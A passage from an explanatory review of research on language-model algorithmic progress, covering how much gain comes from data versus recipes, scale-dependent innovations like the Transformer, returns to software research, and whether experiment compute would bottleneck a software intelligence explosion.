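The models within each of Ho and colleagues' three families share a recipe, so differences in software can't distort the slope, and all three families imply progress of at least 4× a year. Mertens and colleagues allow for differences between developers and find 7.5× of shared progress over roughly two years, or 2.7× a year. Neither study is conclusive, because Ho and colleagues' families all come from one company, and Mertens and colleagues can't separate compute from software when both differ between a single developer's models.

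Anson Ho calls Whitfill's objection potentially devastating, but he still thinks several-fold progress per year is likely because different methods all support that estimate.

### How much comes from data

If software efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times more efficient than that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Anson Ho points out that the two designs don't look nearly that different, and thinks much of the improvement came from better data.

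*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) makes this argument most fully. Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2, although the two have almost the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble what benchmarks test. Millidge compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, and suspects that Llama 2 would still do better than Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008.

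Developers spend heavily on such data. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each have yearly revenue of around $1 billion. Experts write questions and worked answers, and engineers build reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice settings such as replicas of shopping websites. Millidge sees the need for this work as a reason to expect slower progress towards general intelligence, because covering every human skill this way would be slow and very expensive.

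Millidge admits to offering experience rather than detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison also doesn't hold compute fixed, because Qwen3's larger dataset takes more compute to process. Millidge therefore proposed testing old and new training recipes on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind. The recipes ranged from that of GPT-2, from 2019, to that of OLMo 2, an open model representing 2025. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, whose creators trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model. They scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 12, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale,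 data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

The combined gain was surprisingly small. Patel and Han found that moving from the old recipe and data to the new ones gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. If the two separate gains had multiplied, the total would have been 44×. The yearly rate is also much slower than 3×. Patel and Han suggest that some improvements help only in larger runs or with longer texts, and that different data would have helped more on harder benchmarks.

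Their result supports Millidge on filtering, but they did not test synthetic data, expert-written examples or reinforcement-learning environments. Filtering may also help frontier models less than the result suggests, because a large model can absorb much more poor text than a small one, and strict filtering may leave too little text to train it on. The main benefit of better recipes may be that they keep very large runs from failing, which a test on small models can't show. Most of the datasets also come from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and developers can filter a fixed archive only so far. Whether data can keep driving progress therefore depends largely on the sources that Patel and Han left out.

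### Byrnes's breakdown

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) lists the known improvements and estimates how much each contributed. Byrnes is not a specialist in training language models and substantially revised the essay after readers criticised it. The revised version has five categories.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture of experts, better optimisers | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the Transformer and one correction to scaling |
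| Longer context windows | Ways to store and process long texts with less memory | Very important, but no figure |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written, synthetic and better-filtered text | Important, but no general figure |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | None |

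Nearly all current language models use the Transformer, a neural-network design. A gain of 10× since 2018 is about 30% a year, far below the usual estimates.

Byrnes checked the breakdown against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy reported matching GPT-2's performance for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original training run in 2019, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes suggests this might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimisation and 8× from data. Optimisation is also a software improvement, but it mostly makes the same operations run faster, so it raises throughput without reducing the training compute required. Algorithms and data alone would account for 40×, or 1.7× a year, which is close to Patel and Han's 1.57×. The agreement is only suggestive, because Byrnes chose the factors to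 fit the total.

Byrnes is especially sceptical of a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was improving about 4× a year. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 16,000× in seven years. Byrnes suspects double-counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the chips are hard to connect. Its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%. Amodei might count their work as a 1.5× gain in efficiency, but anyone who counted the new chips at 60% utilisation has already included that gain. One reader's figures fit this account, with reported utilisation in large training runs staying between about 30% and 55% since 2019, even as the runs grew enormously.

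Other readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average over seven years. Byrnes accepted the correction but doubted that progress had sped up so much, since the easiest improvements should have come first. Unlike Byrnes, Amodei has access to Anthropic's unpublished methods.

The longest reply, written mostly with Claude, argued that Byrnes had counted too few inventions. Byrnes had relied on a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that tested only a handful, while recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use many more. According to the reply, one of these inventions, an optimiser called Muon, gives a gain of about 2× by itself. Gundlach answered that the study covered only the period up to mid-2023. Byrnes raised the estimate for core algorithms from 3–5× to 10×.

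The same reader pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, needed about a tenth as much compute as two 2023 model families to reach the same score on one benchmark, and saw this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes noted that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books, so the data could explain the result equally well. Either way, the older model was more efficient, which is a clear example of the differences between developers that Whitfill warned about.

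Another objection is that algorithms and data can't be fully separated. A reinforcement-learning environment is useless without an algorithm that can learn from it, and a better algorithm can produce better synthetic data. By the same reasoning, Byrnes should count reinforcement learning as an efficiency gain, because a small model trained with it can match a larger one trained without it. This argument is strong for benchmark performance, and it helps explain why estimates that include post-training are higher than Byrnes's.

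It can't explain the historical 3×, because Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and their data stop in 2023. Byrnes argues that better training data would also have helped only slightly on that measure, and attributes most of the 3× to the adoption of the Transformer and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text. Both changes save more compute as training runs grow.

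## Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

Researchers call an innovation scale-dependent if its efficiency gain grows with the size of the training run. Such innovations make it hard to separate software progress from growth in compute. Suppose a new design matches the old one with half the compute in small runs and a tenth of the compute in very large runs. A developer that adopts the design and then buys enough chips to move from small runs to very large ones will see its measured software efficiency rise fivefold, even if its researchers invent nothing else. Some of the software progress in the estimates of 3× to 60× a year could therefore be the result of growth in compute.

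### The search for a 22,000-fold gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the software behind language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the study that Byrnes relied on, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the inventions responsible.

The first experiments were ablations, which swap one component of a model for an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. The model was a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. A newer activation function, which controls how each artificial neuron responds to its input, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and moving a normalisation step by a factor of 1.87. Changing the schedule that sets the size of each training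 adjustment made less than 5% difference.

Multiplying these gains together would overstate their total. When the researchers reverted four components at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, not the roughly 3.5 times predicted from the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the parts don't fit. In all, the ablations account for less than 10× of the 22,000×. Innovations the researchers took from other papers add less than another 10×.

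They found most of the rest by training models of different sizes. The main design before the Transformer was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A revised version of the paper gives 7.9 and 29 times. By contrast, a Transformer with 2017-style components improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, so the gains from later refinements do not seem to depend on scale.

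The gap grows because the two designs have different scaling exponents. The part of the loss that can be reduced falls as T^(−0.093) for the Transformer and T^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where T is training compute. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or T^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with T. The Transformer's advantage grows as T^0.39, so it increases by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute.

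The other large gain came from the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text. Under the 2020 scaling laws, developers would increase model size in proportion to compute^0.73 and text only in proportion to compute^0.27. Under the correction, they would increase both at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues used the scaling equations, without training any models, to calculate how much compute the older advice requires relative to the newer advice for the same performance. By their formula, it requires only 1.2× as much at 10^20 FLOP, but about 9× as much at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

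Extrapolated to 2023 compute, the gains total 6,930× in the first version of the paper and 3,360× in the revision. The Transformer and the rebalancing account for 88% of the revised total on a log scale. Better data, better tokenization and many small inventions might explain the remaining factor of about 6.5 between 3,360× and 22,000×.

### What the result does to measured progress

A steady yearly rate of software progress can be an illusion if most of the gain came from two inventions. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same modern design every year with more compute. Its software efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

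*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the first version's figures to estimate the size of this effect. It estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, or about 3.5× a year, as compute grew. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, or about 1.9× a year, and almost all of that gain would have come from the switch to the Transformer.

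In the earlier example, where compute grew 5× a year and software 3×, compute's share of the growth in effective compute was 59%. If part of the software gain grew as T^0.39, a fivefold increase in compute would supply 1.9× of the 3×, and compute's share would rise to 82%. But that extra share belongs to compute and the Transformer jointly, because the same chips would have achieved much less without the Transformer.

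Scale dependence would also make a compute threshold last longer. With algorithmic gains of 1.9× a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP now would still take about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in three years, roughly four times as much as with gains of 3× a year. Forethought infers that capping the size of training runs would be more effective than earlier estimates imply. Trying to slow algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow would be less effective, because larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice.

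The finding is compatible with Mertens and colleagues' evidence that small models improved fastest, because small models can improve quickly even when their architecture improves slowly. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text and measured loss, while the small models that Mertens and colleagues tracked also benefited from better data and distillation. In Patel and Han's small training runs, better data helped much more than better recipes did, which fits both results.

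### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Gundlach and colleagues' largest runs used about 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated to about 10^23. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic and points out that scale dependence may vary with scale. The LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so even the 26× figure involves some extrapolation. To match a Transformer trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP, an LSTM 26 times less efficient would need almost 8 × 10^17, well above what the team used for any LSTM.

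Small errors in the exponents have large effects over such a distance. In the revised paper, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total gain from 3,360× to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain throughout that range, so the paper's qualitative conclusion is much more reliable than its estimate of the total gain.

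The exponents also depend on how well the researchers tuned each design. Developers have spent years learning to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a standard LSTM setting, reduced a small model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted curve, the same improvement would otherwise take about eight times as much compute. With better tuning, LSTMs might fall behind Transformers more slowly as they grow. However, Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol that also found a steeper exponent for Transformers.

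The study leaves out post-training and data, two sources of progress that matter a great deal today. Gundlach and colleagues do cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, a post-training advance, was worth about 10× in pretraining compute. They ran no experiments on data, relying instead on other research in which one carefully filtered dataset gave a 10× gain but most common web datasets were within 3× of each other. They exclude these gains from their total.

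We don't know whether those omissions make scale look more or less important. Forethought argues that reinforcement learning for reasoning probably works better at scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward success, but nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. Data filtering may work less well at scale. Mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues counted as a fixed gain of 2×, now looks scale-dependent. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

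### A test at two sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked the same question with a simpler design in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or hurts until compute increases. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They measured a technique's gain as the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss. A value below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

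| Technique | Classification | Gain, 50M model | Gain, 110M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (shares stored data to save memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (considers only some earlier tokens) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention (moves less data within the chip) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps values in a stable range) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
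| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The three independent techniques together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that progress could continue on fixed hardware, because the last three techniques help even tiny models. But the combined gain from those techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it did depend on compute in this test. The two compute-dependent techniques did less harm in the larger model but still didn't help, at least by the reported gains.

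The results for sparse attention are also inconsistent. On the larger model, it reached a lower loss than the unmodified version (3.42 against 3.54). Under the paper's definition, that should give a gain above 1, but the reported gain is 0.96. If the loss is correct, sparse attention hurt the smaller model and helped the larger one, and the case for scale dependence is stronger than the table suggests. The evidence is weak either way, because it comes from two models of similar size.

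The paper takes its largest gains from other people's results. The original Transformer matched the best earlier translation systems with 20 to 50 times less compute, and mixture of experts gave a gain of 7× to 11×. The 11× figure compares the training time of DeepSeek-V3 with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways. Josephson (2025), a co-author of the paper, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent innovations account for about 99% of the cumulative gain.

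The translation results offer a rough check on Gundlach and colleagues' estimates. Their fitted curves give the Transformer an advantage of about 91× at the compute used in the 2017 experiments that introduced it, about two to four times the gain that Sanderson and colleagues inferred from those experiments. The figures needn't match, because translation is a different task and the older systems were not all LSTMs. But the fitted curves give the higher figure, so the much longer extrapolation to 10^23 FLOP may be too high.

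### Returns to software research

Scale dependence matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which automated research accelerates AI progress on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Those forecasts depend on the returns to software research, r, defined as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If doubling cumulative research input would quadruple efficiency, r is 2.

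The threshold for r is 1. In the simplest model, AI does all the research, and the amount it does is proportional to software efficiency, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When r is 2, each takes 71% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. When r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows.

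A common way to estimate r from past data is

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

with both growth rates on a log scale. Suppose efficiency grows 3× a year and research inputs, such as researchers and the compute for their experiments, grow 2.5×. Then r = ln 3 / ln 2.5 = 1.2, just above the threshold. If efficiency grows 10× a year instead, r is 2.5. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

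These estimates attribute all of the growth in efficiency to research. If some of it came from applying existing techniques in larger training runs, the numerator of r is too large, and that part of the growth would disappear during an intelligence explosion on fixed chips. Replacing Forethought's 3.5× a year with its fixed-compute rate of 1.9× would roughly halve r, reducing an estimate of 1.2 to 0.6.

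### Davidson's correction

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence lowers r, but argues that the correction is probably small because AI companies are likely to measure progress by comparing this year's software with last year's. Both already use the Transformer, so its growing advantage over the LSTM cancels out, and only techniques introduced since the last comparison can inflate the result. Comparing every model with an LSTM would instead credit the Transformer with a larger gain each year.

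Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP, and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and better algorithms. With the 2025 algorithms, matching the 2026 model would have taken 10^26 FLOP. The gain measured at the new scale is therefore 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3×.

With fixed chips, however, the company could not have tripled its training compute, so the gain should be measured at the old scale of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model trained at that scale with the 2026 algorithms. The gain is then 2.5×, so scale dependence has exaggerated progress only slightly.

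The effect on r is larger. Before rounding, the gain at the new scale is 3.3×, and ln 2.5 / ln 3.3 is about 0.76, so the correction lowers r by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.3 would fall to 1.0, the threshold. More frequent measurement would shrink the correction. Davidson guesses that companies measure every few months, and if compute triples in a year, it grows about 1.3× in three months. The correction in the same example would then lower r by only about 7%.

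Davidson's invented numbers don't seem too favourable to the argument. They imply that the gain from each year's new techniques grows as T^0.26, compared with T^0.39 for the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. That is a lot of scale dependence to expect from an ordinary year, given how little Gundlach and colleagues found in later refinements to the Transformer. Newer versions of mixture of experts could be an exception.

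Larger training runs may also help researchers discover techniques in the first place. Forethought describes pools of innovations that open up as compute grows. A technique that hurts small models but helps large ones will look like a failure until someone tests it in a large enough run. Measuring progress frequently does not solve this problem, because past progress took place while new pools kept opening. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might use up the pools already open, and r would fall.

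Josephson reports that Davidson answered a similar worry earlier by arguing that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer developers can afford frontier-sized runs. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. This also weakens the case for a bottleneck, because a company with today's chips could keep running experiments of that size during an explosion. Forethought adds that if an explosion began at a much higher level of compute, more innovations might be available than were available to past researchers. Scale dependence makes the historical record a less reliable guide to r, but it doesn't show that the true value must be lower.

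### The missing measurements

A developer could measure the size of Davidson's correction by training models with last year's algorithms and this year's, each at several levels of compute. Comparing the results would show the gain at the old scale and the new one, and repeating this every year would show whether gains at fixed compute are shrinking. Davidson wants AI companies to publish such data. The fellows interviewed in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) also argue for this, since the companies hold the data needed to settle the question.

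The data would be valuable because the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, more than all the other parameters combined. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 models, but one loss per model gives only a single point on each recipe's scaling curve, which can't show how the recipe's advantage changes with scale. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses what further data would help outsiders interpret the published losses.

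Researchers outside the companies could test part of the argument with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight Nvidia chips of a type released in 2017. Their revised curves imply that an LSTM would need roughly 200 times as much compute, or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, to match a Transformer trained with 10^19 FLOP. This is a tiny fraction of the compute used in a frontier training run. If the LSTM needed much less, the extrapolation to 10^23 would be too steep. A comparable test for reasoning models would be harder because, as far as Forethought knows, there is no agreed way to measure how well reinforcement learning generalises to unfamiliar tasks, and that generalisation is probably its main benefit.

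## Whether the number of experiments is the limit

A developer's chips limit how many ideas it can test as well as how large a model it can train. According to the throughput argument, the number of tests sets the pace of software progress. Researchers usually can't tell which ideas work without testing them, and tests take chips and time, so extra researchers soon end up waiting for results. If this argument is right, many of the gains credited to better algorithms and data also depended on compute, and automating research would speed up progress by far less than it would increase the number of researchers.

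### One idea's route to a large model

Suppose a researcher thinks of a new way for a model to store long texts. The idea has to pass three tests of increasing size before it goes into a frontier training run. The chips in the table are the same as in the earlier example, each delivering 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The staff times are invented but plausible.

| Size of test | Chips | Running time | Staff time | Gain if staff work 10× faster |
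|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 100 | 1 hour | 16 hours | 6.7× |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1,000 | 3.9 days | 1 day | 1.2× |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 39 days | 3 days | 1.07× |

Faster staff would greatly shorten the small test but have little effect on the large one, which also has to wait for chips. A research fleet of 100,000 chips can run ten of the large tests at a time, so if 100 ideas were ready, the last ten would wait almost a year to start. Staff attention is also scarce, because someone has to choose which ideas go forward, interpret the results and make the new technique work with the others.

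In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered what would happen if each worker were replaced by 30 digital copies that each thought 30 times faster, a 900-fold increase in labour. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run, and one said experiments were already waiting for compute. They said that coding time usually limits small experiments, and that large ones lose little time to bugs because developers find most bugs at small scale. Their estimates of the speed-up in AI progress ranged from 2× to 20×.

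The interviews are weak evidence because they covered five people from the interviewers' own networks. The scenario was also generous in assuming enough extra compute to run all the copies. On a fixed stock of chips, the copies would compete with the experiments for compute.

### What ten times the labour buys

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs. The simplest common one is the Cobb-Douglas form. Ryan Greenblatt's best guess for AI research, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is

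progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

where progress means the speed of algorithmic progress and every quantity is relative to today's. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the speed. Ten times the labour on the same compute gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5×. Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these give 2× and 5×.

Labour here means how fast the whole staff works. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less than making everyone ten times faster, and so would speeding up only part of the job. In a note on researcher uplift at Anthropic, METR (2026) applies the same form to a researcher's output, divided into code and everything else. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes only that part ten times more productive, output rises by 10^0.5, or 3.2×, which by Greenblatt's formula makes algorithmic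 progress 1.9× faster. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which more labour does not speed up, so staff who worked ten times faster at everything would make AI progress as a whole about 2.7× faster.

The exponents are guesses, and other guesses give compute more weight. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who thought that ten times the compute would make the programme "maybe five times faster". That implies a compute exponent of 0.7, though the researcher may also have been counting compute for final training runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, partly to simplify the model.

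In a Cobb-Douglas world, more labour always helps. The throughput argument in its strong form says that the gains run out, which requires a different equation, the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) form:

progress = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is R&D compute, L is labour, and α is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the equation becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With K fixed at 1, the speed of progress can then never exceed α^(1/ρ). For example, if σ is 0.7 and the two inputs have equal weight, ρ is −0.43 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.33), or about 5, so even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would make software progress only about five times faster.

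| Labour | Cobb-Douglas (Greenblatt's exponents) | CES, σ = 0.83 | CES, σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.5× | 2.8× | 2.4× |
| 100× | 13× | 6× | 3.7× |
| 1,000× | 45× | 10× | 4.5× |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32× | 5× |

The Cobb-Douglas and CES forms barely differ at ten times the labour, so experience with modest speed-ups reveals little about which is right. Greenblatt trusts the Cobb-Douglas form only for increases below about 30×. The interviews don't show which is right either. For 900 times the labour, the CES columns would give about 10× and 4.5×, both inside the interviewees' range. The Cobb-Douglas column would give 42×, but it would give 6.5×, also inside the range, if only the 30-fold gain in thinking speed counted and not the extra copies.

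The ceiling also depends on compute's weight, α, which people discuss much less than σ. If σ is 0.7, an α of 0.3 raises the ceiling from 5 to about 17, and an α of 0.7 lowers it to 2.3.

### Epoch's case for a strong bottleneck

The figure of 0.7 comes from Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which argues that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that such an explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. The essay says that assumption is probably wrong, because research also needs data from experiments. It notes that AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress among various software fields, each at 3–4× a year. To estimate how strongly experiments limit progress, it uses Oberfield and Raval's (2014) figure of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution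 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. With that value, the essay says, an explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times more efficient.

The essay doesn't show how it gets from the elasticity to that last figure, but the returns to software research, r, suggest one way to derive it. In the earlier example, research inputs grow 2.5× a year, efficiency grows 3× a year and r is 1.2, so all past research adds up to about 1.1 years of work at today's pace. A year at the 5× ceiling adds five years' worth, which multiplies the total by 5.6 and efficiency by 5.6^1.2, or about 8. The second year only doubles efficiency. By the end of the third, software is slightly less efficient than it would have been if research inputs had kept growing at 2.5× a year. A strong bottleneck would therefore allow a burst of progress and then a slowdown.

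The matching growth rates are weaker evidence than they look, because nearly every input to AI has grown quickly at the same time. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some measured software progress may be a by-product of larger training runs. Epoch AI argues that decades of automated programming have brought science only marginal benefits, but it made that argument no later than early 2025, before coding agents did much of the work at AI companies. The essay describes its evidence as low-quality and does not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

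### Davidson's replies

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replies partly by questioning whether the borrowed elasticity applies to AI research. Economists often estimate it from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. The estimates cover additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. They also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input, and AI researchers might reorganise in days. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model first, which has no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

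These are good reasons to distrust a σ of 0.7, but they don't establish a better value. Davidson's range, roughly 0.83 to 1, comes from thinking about what abundant labour could do and asking researchers. Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below 10× implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible, but these judgments give someone who finds a 5× maximum believable no particular reason to change their mind.

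The other replies describe ways around the bottleneck, and the most obvious is to run small experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI was predicting how a training recipe would scale, which is easier than finding out whether an untested technique will help. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

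Choosing experiments better looks more promising. AI systems doing research could catch subtle design errors, watch every run and stop it once the answer was clear. The interviewees disagreed about how much this would save. One thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better could help a great deal. Another thought that people already choose well and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at the company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

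The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls this skill research taste. In the model, automating more coding helps less and less as compute for experiments runs short, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Better taste could therefore raise the ceiling itself. If the survey's sixfold gain multiplied a ceiling of 5, the new ceiling would be 30.

Davidson's most important reply is that efficiency gains free up compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. In the CES equation, K then rises along with L and the ceiling rises in proportion, so a tenfold efficiency gain would raise a ceiling from 5 to 50.

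Sceptics can answer that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training run. More efficient algorithms don't change how many runs of that size fit on a fixed stock of chips, so the limit would remain. Davidson thinks this argument wrongly implies that algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is evidence against the view that such experiments are all that matters, but weaker evidence against the view that they are one of two inputs, since the number of researchers rose steeply over the same decade.

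Some research, such as work on prompts, fine-tuning and the software around a model, needs few large experiments. Davidson argues that a developer needs only one productive route, so a bottleneck has to block every route to stop progress. One interviewee thought that fine-tuning is limited more by talent than by compute. But nobody has shown that these kinds of work can replace better pretraining for long.

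Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That estimate depends mostly on the ways around the bottleneck. The calculation above gives only about a 60-fold gain in the first year if r is 1.2 and the ceiling is fixed at 32×.

### Estimates from company data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the borrowed elasticity with one from AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the way companies responded should reveal σ:

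ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/c)

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and c is the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company uses 5 times as much compute per employee if σ is 0.7, and about 400 times as much if σ is 2.6.

They then estimated a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments run at the same scale as the company's own training runs. In this version, compute per employee has to rise as models grow, regardless of prices, so they added a term for training compute to the equation.

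| Data used | σ, labour and raw compute | σ, labour and frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A σ of 2.58 means that labour can easily replace compute, so limited compute puts no ceiling on progress. Whitfill and Wu conclude that an intelligence explosion is plausible in this case. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved, and if they did, human researchers alone could set one off.

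The second column deserves little weight. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the equation largely relates training compute to itself. The estimate of σ then depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices.

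The ratio has probably not stayed constant. Since GPT-4, OpenAI's total computing power has grown far faster than the training compute of most leading models. Unless research received a much smaller share of the chips, OpenAI could run several times as many frontier-sized experiments as before.

The estimate of 2.58 in the first column is also less certain than it looks. With a different way of pricing compute, it falls to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this qualitatively unchanged, although a value below 1 makes labour and compute weak complements rather than substitutes. In practice the difference is small, since a σ of 0.89 with equal weights implies a ceiling above 300×. The data are rough as well. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

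Later work has not resolved the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experimental compute out of its model, so its simulations can't show how often a shortage of experiments would prevent an intelligence explosion.

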